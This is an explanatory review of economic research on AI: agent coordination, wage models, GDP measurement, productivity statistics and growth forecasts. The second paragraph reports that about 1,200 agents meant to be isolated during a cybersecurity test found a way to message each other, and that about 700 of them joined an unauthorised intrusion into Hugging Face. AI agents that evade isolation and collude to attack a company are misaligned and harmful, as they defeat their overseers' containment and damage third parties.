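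Teams of AI agents do better when the work is easy to split and a coordinator directs them. Fortune (2025) reported that on financial-analysis tasks, agents under a single coordinator performed 80 per cent better than one agent, while agents working in parallel without a coordinator performed 57 per cent better. But teams also use more compute. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, the extra compute accounts for most of their apparent advantage, with some important exceptions.

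In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of coordination because the agents did not do their assigned tasks. It is also evidence that hundreds of agents can work together on a task nobody wanted done, so a firm needs its agents to share its goals as well as be able to communicate.

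Teams of AIs seem to have problems familiar from human firms. The working paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* found that almost all the failures in 1,642 runs of AI teams fitted the standard problems of organising people. This supports applying the theory of the firm to AI, though AI teams may need different solutions.

Coordination may limit research too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes counting "parallelization technology", the means of dividing up work and combining the results, as a separate input. If it is scarcer than research effort, adding researchers, human or artificial, achieves little.

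### Who helps whom

Imas and colleagues summarise coordination in a single number. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) explicitly models one part of it, asking for help. In the model, workers attempt problems and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable "solvers".

Suppose workers can solve half of all problems and a solver can solve nine-tenths. If answering a request takes a quarter as long as attempting a problem, one solver can support eight workers. With the solver's help, the workers solve 7.2 out of 8 problems instead of 4. The solver therefore adds 3.2 solved problems, compared with 0.9 from working alone for the same time.

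The effect of AI then depends on which of these jobs it can do:

- If AI works autonomously and knows about as much as human workers, the best solvers switch to supervising AI. The least knowledgeable people lose, because they compete with AI and get worse help.
- If autonomous AI knows as much as solvers, both the most and the least knowledgeable people gain. Some of the weaker solvers go back to routine work.
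- If AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable gain most, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI.

This may explain why trials of chatbots, such as the one with Argentine adults, often find the largest gains among less skilled people, while some studies of whole labour markets find that AI favours the highly skilled. The model assumes that compute is plentiful and human time is the bottleneck.

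### Whole answers and partial answers

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) presents a later model in which each problem has two parts, and AI can be stronger than people at one part and weaker at the other. When AI improves at the part where it is weaker, the effect on wages depends on whether people and AI can combine partial solutions.

Suppose treating a patient requires a diagnosis and a conversation. AI can handle the diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases and the conversation in 50 per cent. A nurse can handle the diagnosis in 30 per cent and the conversation in 80 per cent. If the difficulties of the two parts are unrelated, AI alone succeeds in 45 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.5). If the nurse takes over just the conversation, the two together succeed in 72 per cent (0.9 × 0.8). The nurse therefore completes 27 of every 55 cases that AI can't finish alone, or 49 per cent. If helping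 takes half as long as attempting a whole case, the nurse can help with two of these cases in the time one attempt takes, adding 0.98 successful cases on average.

If AI's success rate at conversation rises to 70 per cent, AI alone succeeds in 63 per cent of cases, but the team still succeeds in 72 per cent. In every 100 cases, the nurse rescues only 9 of the 37 that AI would fail alone, and adds 0.49. Under competition the nurse's wage equals this contribution, so the wage halves.

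The result is reversed if each side can offer only a complete solution, as in the 100-question test. It is then profitable for the nurse to take the cases and consult AI about the hard ones. With the cost of AI's time subtracted, the same formulas give a wage of 0.37 before the improvement and 0.42 after it.

The conclusion depends on the assumption about communication. An earlier version of the paper, *The Turing Valley* (2024), assumed that partial solutions always combine, and concluded that AI progress in areas where AI is weak always lowers total labour income. Riedl and Weidmann found a modest synergy between people and chatbots, which suggests that real conversations combine some partial solutions, but doesn't show how often this happens at work.

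### Benchmark scores and value in a firm

An agent's score alone can overstate or understate what it adds to a firm. In Imas and colleagues' example, an AI with a skill of 3 at both tasks would outscore every person. But if it coordinated only as well as the average person, it would need a skill of about 4.7 to produce as much per copy as a team of coders and writers produces per person. Conversely, raising minimal AGI's coordination from 0.78 to 0.95 would increase its output per copy by more than half without changing its score on either task.

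In Ide and Talamàs's model, the score gives the right value for one more copy of the AI. Every person already has as many copies as they can work with, so the next copy works alone and adds what it can do alone. But the score doesn't measure how a better AI changes the value of human work, which halved in one version of the nurse example and rose in the other.

Scores on real tests also vary widely depending on how much of the job the tests include. Imas and colleagues cite tests by Mercor, a company that evaluates AI on professional work, in which models scored up to 67 per cent on self-contained tasks but only 24 per cent on work with many steps. The figures come from 2025 and early 2026, so today's models would probably do better on both. The two tests also used different tasks, so the gap isn't a clean measure of how much performance drops between a single task and a whole job.

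Imas and colleagues suggest testing how output grows with the number of identical copies of an AI while holding the compute per copy fixed. This would measure coordination separately from skill. They also want data on each firm's AI spending alongside its payroll, because a headcount misses most of the workforce of a firm that runs mainly on AI. Ide and Talamàs's results also call for testing how often people and AI, working together, solve problems that neither can solve alone.

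## What do economic statistics show so far?

AI can affect economic growth in two ways, which news reports often merge. Companies spend money on chips and data centres to build AI, and the people who use it may get more done. A country can have a lot of this spending without its people getting more done. Only the second effect shows what machine intelligence adds to output. The evidence here comes from the United States, because it has most of the leading AI companies and publishes unusually detailed data.

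### Spending on building AI

American investment in data centres, and in computers and communications equipment, has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) notes that this already exceeds the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Some of that equipment is unrelated to AI. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI infrastructure alone was 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share.

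Furman, a former White House economist, estimated how different the economy would be without the boom using FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. Furman entered the spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. In the model, this spending raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

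The effect is small mainly because of imports. Economists calculate GDP as

GDP = domestic spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because the spending figures include goods made abroad. If an American company buys a $50,000 server from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $50,000, and GDP stays the same. Furman assumes that imports account for 90 per cent of the spending on computers, 80 per cent on communications equipment and 10 per cent on construction, or about 75 per cent overall. On those assumptions, American producers received only about 0.3 percentage points of the extra 1.3 per cent of GDP.

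Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter, compared with 12.7 per cent for all business investment. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that computer and software investment added about as much to GDP growth that quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

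The boom may also have displaced other investment. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Construction of factories, offices and other commercial buildings, excluding data centres and power, fell 13 per cent in a year. One likely reason is higher interest rates, which Furman's simulation includes.

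Furman's estimate of the total effect on GDP doubles to 0.6 per cent when he counts the gain in AI stocks as well as the building, because the gain makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend. If the building and the stock gains both ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year.

These are differences in the level of GDP that built up over more than two years, so the 0.3 per cent amounts to just over 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. The true effect could be larger. Furman warns in *What If?* that FRB/US tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it on data from calm periods.

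### The missing Nvidia profits

The trade data also have a gap. Nvidia designs chips in the United States, pays foreign companies to make them, and sells them abroad to foreign server makers, who sell the finished servers to American data centres. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives the example of a chip that Nvidia pays $10,000 to have made and sells for $40,000. The server maker then resells it for $50,000.

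| | Correct accounts | Actual accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data-centre owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (the value Nvidia adds) | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to US GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

The export goes unrecorded because customs officials count goods that cross the American border, and these chips are already abroad when Nvidia sells them. A separate payment to Nvidia for its designs would count as an export of intellectual property, but no foreign company makes one. Apple's phones don't cause the same problem because Apple adds its markup after a phone enters the country, so the import price doesn't include it.

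Nobody measures the missing transactions, so Epoch AI estimated them from Nvidia's profits. It took the company's worldwide operating income, removed one-off inventory charges, and multiplied the rest by the share that Nvidia books in the United States. By this measure, official figures have understated American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. If Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially, the gap will approach two percentage points by the end of 2028.

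The evidence that the gap exists is strong. Epoch AI looked for the money in every plausible category of exports, didn't find it, and confirmed its analysis with the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts. Taiwan's statisticians also leave the money out, as they should, so no country's GDP includes it. The size of the gap is less certain. Operating income could overstate it if some chips enter the United States at cost, or understate it because Nvidia's American expenses are deducted from that income. The figure for 2028 is only an extrapolation from one company's unusually high profits.

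Nvidia earned around $120 billion before tax in the United States in 2025, or nearly 0.4 per cent of GDP. The missing value is therefore about as large as Furman's estimate for the entire building boom. But it still comes from building AI, so it would be the same size even if nobody used the chips.

### Output gained from using AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far, though they expect large and lasting effects eventually. They think the recent improvement in American productivity is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI, and report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

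Output per hour in non-farm businesses grew 2.0 per cent in 2023, 3.2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the year to the third quarter of 2026 it grew 2.4 per cent. Since late 2019 it has grown 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 per cent since 1947.

These figures rule out a very large effect, unless something else was lowering productivity at the same time. The supply of machine intelligence grew several-fold a year over this period, yet productivity growth was fastest in 2024 and is now close to its long-run average. The figures can't rule out a modest effect, because output per hour also depends on ordinary equipment, management and how busy firms are, and nobody knows how it would have changed without AI. The data are also noisy. The Bureau of Labor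 Statistics first put the latest yearly growth at 2.1 per cent and raised it to 2.4 a month later, a revision as large as many plausible estimates of AI's contribution. Correcting for Nvidia could add about 0.4 points, since non-farm business is only three-quarters of GDP, but that would again be output from building AI.

Comparing industries is more informative, because a general upswing should lift them all. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts American industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity grows faster in the highly exposed group, which includes finance and professional services. But this was also true before generative AI, and the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady. A widening gap between their growth rates would be better evidence that AI is raising productivity.

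In a BEA working paper, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared the quarter of industries that used AI most with the rest, before and after 2021. In their main model, AI use was associated with higher productivity and lower use of inputs. The results were weaker when they assumed a different date for when AI became widespread. Their data end in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and they counted firms that had only tested AI as users, so the results are limited evidence about the effects of today's models.

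Workers' share of non-farm business output, measured as pay and benefits, was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent over the year after inflation, much less than output per hour. We would expect this if machines were taking over work and their owners were keeping the income from it.

However, labour's share was already falling before anyone used chatbots at work. The other 47.3 per cent includes interest, depreciation, mineral royalties and the profits of firms with little competition, as well as income from machines. To link the fall to AI, economists would need to know how much of that 47.3 per cent comes from AI, which the accounts don't list separately.

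### What the national accounts leave out

AI may already be producing a lot that statisticians don't count. If someone pays a translator $100 to translate a family letter one year and uses a free chatbot for the same job the next, they are better off, but GDP falls by $100. Similarly, if a $20 subscription gives access to a much better model than it did last year, statisticians record the same $20 of output unless they adjust for quality.

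That adjustment is hard to make when quality changes this fast. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) attempted it for the United States. They estimated how much electricity AI data centres used, converted it into hours of chip time, and valued those hours at rental prices. By this estimate, spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. They then built a price index from the cheapest model at each level of performance. Adjusted for longer answers, the index fell about 94 per cent, or 16-fold, a year.

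If spending grows 2.4-fold each year and each dollar buys 16 times as much as the year before, the output of running AI models grows about 39-fold a year. Statistical agencies regard a quality-adjusted price fall of 20 to 30 per cent a year as exceptional. Korinek and McKelvey had to assume that computing is split equally between running models and research and training, because companies don't publish the split. They also acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not bring equally large gains in economic value.

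When AI prices fall quickly, AI's measured contribution to GDP growth depends heavily on which year's prices are used, even if quantities are measured perfectly. Suppose consumers spend 0.1 per cent of GDP on AI both this year and last, but get 16 times as much for it this year. The extra AI adds 1.5 per cent to GDP at last year's prices, but less than 0.1 per cent at this year's. The US method for calculating GDP averages the two, which would give about 0.8 per cent.

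GDP doesn't separately count most of the AI that businesses buy, because it is an intermediate input, something a firm uses up in making what it sells. GDP counts only final sales, to avoid counting the same value twice. If an accountancy firm spends $1,000 on AI and sells $10,000 of tax advice to households, GDP includes the $10,000 but doesn't add the $1,000.

In September 2025, economists at Goldman Sachs calculated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from the official figures because AI is treated as an intermediate input (Fortune, 2025). But this treatment doesn't by itself hide any output. If AI lets accountants advise more households, their extra sales enter GDP, though they are counted as the output of accountancy and not of AI. If statisticians correct the price of the AI that firms buy, the AI industry's real output rises, its customers' real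 inputs rise equally, and GDP is unchanged. Only the customers' measured TFP falls, because some of the output previously attributed to their own efficiency is now attributed to the AI they bought.

Statisticians do miss some output when they mismeasure the final product. For many services they work out the quantity from revenue, so if accountants halve their prices and serve twice as many households, the statistics may show no growth. Statisticians also generally value software that a firm writes for its own use at what it cost to write, so if AI halves that cost, measured investment can fall although the software is just as useful. Carollo and colleagues find that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because sellers have added AI features. To the extent that customers value those features, the price increase reflects extra output that the statistics may record as inflation.

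These gaps make it likely that AI has added more to the economy than the statistics show, but nobody has a reliable total. The gaps could more plausibly explain half a percentage point of missing growth than five percentage points.

### The argument from delay

Another explanation is that the gains haven't arrived yet. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to Highfill and Samuels, economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology had contributed a great deal to growth. This was partly because the production and use of computers sped up in the 1990s, and partly because measurement changed. The BEA began to count software as investment only in 1999, and price indices for computers improved. Even then, economists found that most of the gain came from making and installing the technology,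 with limited evidence of wider benefits from using it.

The productivity J-curve, an idea from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why a new technology might lower measured productivity at first. To use the technology well, firms have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and reorganise their data. This work is an investment, but the accounts mostly don't record it as one.

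Suppose a firm has 100 workers, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Sales drop by 10 per cent while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although the ten have produced something valuable. The next year the ten return to their usual jobs, and the new methods raise output to 20 per cent above its original level, so measured productivity rises by a third. The statistics exaggerate both the first year's decline and the second year's improvement, and a graph of productivity looks roughly like the letter J.

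The weakness of this argument is that disappointing data seem to confirm it, because a technology that will never do much can look the same for years as one that will do a great deal later. Evidence against the argument would include a slowdown in AI investment with no later rise in productivity. It would also include firms that had finished reorganising around AI and used it heavily for several years, but still produced no more per hour than similar firms that hadn't.

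Current data don't support a deep dip. American productivity is growing faster than in the previous cycle, so any loss from reorganisation has been small or offset by something else. Most firms use AI only lightly, which suggests that the effect is delayed simply because many haven't started reorganising. Soto and colleagues accordingly read the data as showing a building phase, and say that the lack of a clear effect in 2026 doesn't rule out a later one. If consensus on AI's effect took 13 years from the launch of ChatGPT, as it did for computers after Solow's remark, it would come around 2035. But that is a single precedent, and the theory's supporters would be fairer to its critics if they named a date in advance.

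### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In 2015 William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, proposed a set of indicators for something much larger than a productivity boom. By an economic singularity, Nordhaus meant growth of more than 20 per cent a year, brought about by ever better and cheaper computing. The tests come from a simple model in which

growth of output = s × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − s) × growth of labour

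Here s is capital's share of income and h is how much capital improves each year. If capital and labour are substitutes, s rises towards one as capital gets better. Growth then depends less and less on the slow-growing supply of workers, and the extra output pays for more capital.

In Nordhaus's simulation, capital improves by 10 per cent a year, the number of workers is constant, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years, and passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. Wages eventually grow explosively too, even though workers' share falls almost to zero.

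The right-hand column brings the six tests up to date as far as recent data allow.

| A singularity would require | Nordhaus's verdict | Recent American evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | Still ambiguous: published estimates fall on both sides of one |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative | Negative: 2.3% a year since 2019, against 2.2% since 1947 |
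| A rising capital share | Positive | Positive: 47.3%, the highest since 1947 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Negative in 2025: capital input grew 2.7% and output 2.6% |
| Information capital making up more of all capital | Positive | Probably positive: computer investment is growing about three times as fast as business investment |
| Rising TFP growth outside information technology | Negative | No direct update, but overall TFP grew 0.8% in 2025, below its average since 1987 |

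The results have hardly changed. Nordhaus projected that the two positive trends would reach the critical level around 2100 or later, and *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, summarises his conclusion as no singularity before 2100. The capital share has roughly followed that timetable. Nordhaus expected it to rise by 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would go from today's 47.3 per cent to 80 per cent in about 2096.

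Investment has changed much more. In the years just before 2015, computers and similar equipment shrank as a share of the capital stock, but they are now the fastest-growing part of investment. Their share of the capital stock will rise more slowly than their share of investment, because chips lose value within a few years while buildings last for decades.

The tests are better at detecting a singularity that is under way than at giving early warning of one. Nordhaus extended past trends in capital's share of income and in information capital's share of the capital stock, but in the simulation growth stays moderate for decades and then climbs steeply. Extending the trend from the moderate decades would badly misdate the steep climb. The 70-year timetable also depends on capital improving by 10 per cent a year. AI hardware and software improve far faster than that, though they are still a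 small part of all capital.

The last test in the table may be the most useful for separating the effects of building AI infrastructure from the effects of using AI. A building boom can raise investment, profits and the capital share even if nobody finds a good use for the chips, but it can't easily make hospitals, banks and construction firms produce more from the same measured inputs year after year.

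## How much growth do economic models predict?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to well over 20 points. Productivity data can't yet show which forecasts are right, so each forecast depends mostly on its assumptions. Many of the lower forecasts come from the same short formula.

### One formula, two answers

The formula multiplies four numbers:

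TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

Suppose wages for paperwork make up 10 per cent of an economy's costs. If AI cuts the cost of half that paperwork by 40 per cent, the same output costs 2 per cent less to produce (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4), so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 2 per cent. Cost-share rules like this one are accurate only for small changes.

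In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used the formula to estimate AI's effect over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used it too and got an answer ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both calculations:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
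| Cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

All four inputs are higher in the second column, each by a factor of three or less, so their product is about ten times higher (3 × 2.2 × 1.5 × 1.07).

The largest gap is in the share of tasks AI can affect. Acemoglu's 20 per cent is based on researchers' ratings of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel's 60 per cent on researchers' ratings of the abilities that jobs require. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. With this kind of cut-off, a small change in what AI can do may change whether a whole occupation counts as exposed.

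Acemoglu took his figure for the share of tasks worth automating, 23 per cent, from a study of which visual tasks American firms could profitably automate with computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel objected that computing gets cheaper. Using the same study's projections, they estimated that the share would reach about 50 per cent in ten years if costs fell by 22 per cent a year, and about 80 per cent if costs halved every year.

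The estimates of cost savings come from trials of early AI tools. Acemoglu averaged two results, a 40 per cent gain for analysts and a 14 per cent gain for customer-service workers. He left out a trial with programmers because he considered its task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included the programmers, who gained 56 per cent, and put the long-term gain for customer service at about 25 per cent.

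Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI would add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth if every input is at the low end of its plausible range, and 1.24 points if every input is at the high end. They check this range against earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year when European factories adopted electricity in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. In both cases, growth slowed again once firms had adopted the technology, and Aghion and Bunel expect the same with AI unless it also speeds up research.

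*Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The labour productivity range is higher because firms usually buy more equipment when they become more productive.

### Inputs that are out of date

In estimating that firms will use AI for only 23 per cent of suitable tasks, Acemoglu assumes that AI never gets cheaper. In Aghion and Bunel's fastest case, costs halve every year, but even that now looks slow, because prices have fallen much faster for buyers who always switch to the cheapest model. The price of AI is therefore no longer a good reason to expect firms not to use it for the other three-quarters of suitable tasks.

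Slow adoption is a better reason. In late 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Korinek and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Firms that use AI use it only for some tasks and some of the time. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that by mid-2026 people were using AI about 10 per cent of the time on tasks it could help with.

Acemoglu's estimate that AI can affect 20 per cent of tasks also looks too low for a ten-year forecast. By late 2025, people were already using Claude for tasks that make up about 14 per cent of American work. That figure covers only one company's product, leaves out rarely used tasks and gives half weight to tasks in which Claude assists a person.

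If the gain per task is about 30 per cent, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.60, or 0.25 per cent, by mid-2026. That is already more than a third of the gain Acemoglu expected over a decade, but it is far too small to see in the national statistics.

The cost savings are harder to update. The trials behind them tested tools from 2023 or earlier, and AI agents can now do whole tasks that those tools could only help with. But recent trials don't consistently find larger savings. METR's second trial and the one at Alibaba found smaller savings, though METR thinks its figures are too low.

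In 2025, Anthropic researchers Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory used people's conversations with Claude to estimate how much time it saved them on tasks. Korinek and colleagues give the result as a gain of 1.6 in natural logarithms, meaning that people finished a task in about a fifth of the usual time, a saving of about 80 per cent. A saving of that size would raise Acemoglu's ten-year gain from 0.66 to about 2 per cent, and Aghion and Bunel's from 6.8 to about 14 per cent.

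This estimate probably overstates the time saved on an average task. People tend to use Claude for tasks it is good at, and a conversation doesn't show how long they later spend checking or correcting the answer. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from gains about a quarter as large.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Those scenarios, published in September 2026, cover the United States up to 2030. Their publisher, the Anthropic Institute, belongs to a company that sells AI, although the paper does not necessarily represent the company's views. The scenarios show what would follow if AI spread at a given pace, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. McCrory, a co-author, calls them "not predetermined" in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

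The model starts from the task formula and adds three effects. Firms need more capital to run a task once AI automates it, the people who used to do the task need time to find other work, and a richer economy spends more on research. The model treats only "cognitive" occupations such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 per cent of workers, as exposed to AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
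|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP in 2030, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
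| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest case, AI adds about as much TFP in six years as Acemoglu expected in ten. In the extreme case, AI does 30 per cent of all the work that people did before AI, which is almost half of cognitive work. Pay in cognitive occupations ends up 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, and pay in other occupations 34 per cent higher. Total labour income hardly changes, so almost all of the gain in GDP goes to the owners of capital.

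GDP rises much more than TFP in all three cases, because replacing workers with machines adds to the economy's total capacity. In the substantial case, AI does 12 per cent of tasks. Korinek and colleagues' simplified equations then divide the gain in output per worker as follows:

- Doing those tasks more cheaply adds 5.4 per cent, including the extra capital that a larger economy builds.
- Moving work to machines, which frees people for other jobs, adds 6.8 per cent.
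- The tasks that people still do hold output back by 2.0 per cent.
- Capital becomes more expensive as demand for it rises, which subtracts 1.5 per cent.

The total is about 8.7 per cent, close to the full model's 8.3.

The extreme case requires 56 per cent more capital in 2030 than the economy would have had without AI. In the model, an economy has about $3.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. American GDP without AI would be about $34 trillion in 2030, so the extra capital would be worth about $65 trillion. Building most of it in three and a half years would take nearly $19 trillion of investment a year, which is more than half of GDP and more than 20 times what America currently invests in data centres, computers and communications equipment.

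Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital responds strongly to higher returns, because investors worldwide can finance computing equipment and companies can install it within a year or two. Chips are also improving relative to their price, which could greatly reduce the cost of this equipment, but the model omits this effect because it has only one kind of capital. If the supply of capital responded a third as strongly, GDP in the extreme case would rise by 21 per cent instead of 32, and the average wage would fall by 9 per cent instead of rising by 10.

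The 15 per cent growth in the extreme case would not last indefinitely. It comes from AI spreading quickly through existing tasks, and it would slow once AI had taken over most of the tasks it can do. Nearly all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so the weak effects in today's statistics are compatible with all of them.

Faster research contributes almost nothing to the predicted growth. Even in the extreme case, it raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, partly because new ideas take decades to have their full effect. The model also leaves out any effect of research on AI itself, so a user who expects AI to speed up its own development has to enter larger gains by hand.

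Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that outside economists who read a draft disagreed about which scenarios to take seriously. Some regarded the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. More than one said the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

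### When growth pays for more AI

Korinek and colleagues set AI's future abilities by assumption. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), those abilities depend on how much the economy invests in AI. The model is a loop with three parts.

1. Investment buys chips, factories and data centres, and pays for research into better hardware and algorithms. Together these determine "effective compute", the amount of calculation available after allowing for better algorithms.
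2. Effective compute automates work. Using more of it to train models widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and using more of it to run them increases the number of digital workers on each task.
3. Automation raises output, and the economy reinvests part of the extra output in AI.

A made-up example shows how such a loop can speed up or slow down. Suppose $1 trillion of compute adds $2 trillion a year to output, and investors spend half the extra output on more compute. If twice as much compute always adds twice as much output, compute doubles every year. But if each doubling of compute raises the extra output by only 20 per cent, the extra output goes from $2 trillion to $2.4 trillion in the second year and only about $2.7 trillion in the third.

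Epoch AI's model includes several forces that could slow the loop. Companies can't expand factories and data centres instantly, energy is limited, and the waste heat from very large amounts of computing could warm the environment. Tasks that AI can't yet do also limit the gains from automating the rest. Users can add a fixed input, such as land, and can make investors uncertain about what more compute will achieve.

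Other choices in GATE could make growth look too fast. The model leaves out shortages of training data, and it assumes that a single planner sets investment in the interest of consumers as a whole, whereas real investors worry about competitors, lenders and whether customers will pay. But it also leaves out all technological progress outside AI, which makes its predicted growth too slow. GATE is therefore more useful for testing how one assumption affects another than for predicting when growth will accelerate.

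### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti also let automation pay for more automation, but their results for the next few decades are much tamer. In their model, every task is essential and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and everything else stayed the same, output would change by a factor of

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

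where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent. For cognitive work worth a third of GDP, the gain is about 19 per cent when σ is 0.3, 50 per cent when it is 0.5, and 238 per cent when it is 0.75.

This limit matters much less if the economy can quickly put more people and equipment to work on the tasks that AI does not take over, because the formula holds the output of those tasks fixed. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI takes over work worth about 18 per cent of GDP (30 per cent of tasks multiplied by labour's 60 per cent share), and the elasticity is 0.5. The formula gives a maximum gain of 22 per cent, but GDP in the scenario rises by 32 per cent, even though the machines are only about twice as productive as people. GDP can rise this much because displaced workers and new capital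 move into the other tasks and expand their output.

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, which spans decades, better ideas make machines more productive, firms automate more tasks, and the larger economy funds more research. Jones and Tonetti simulate two versions of the model and describe the numbers as preliminary.

In the slower version, machines keep improving relative to people at the pace seen across American business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

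In the faster version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, or 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 per cent in 2030 and approaches 10 per cent in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks, in which case growth eventually falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. This version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, far above actual American productivity growth since then.

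The very long run depends on a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds back into more growth. If Φ is below one,

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1 per cent, economic growth eventually settles at 4 per cent a year if Φ is 0.8, 9 per cent if it is 0.9, and 19 per cent if it is 0.95. If Φ is above one, growth accelerates without limit. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 for the slower version and 2.06 for the faster one. A small error in Φ could therefore greatly change the long-run forecast. It would matter much less over the next few decades, because the economy takes a long time to automate its remaining weak links.

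In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) also concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Jones is one of the economists who worked on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, so the two models differ more because of their assumptions than because they come from rival schools of thought.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to decades in which AI had little effect. In the model, new ideas improve machines in a fixed pattern, but real inventors would have a strong incentive to work on whichever task was holding back the rest. The article also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input, since the slow growth of human labour is the main limit on output. It concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes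 them.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. An economy that grew by 30 per cent a year for 15 years would become about 50 times as large.

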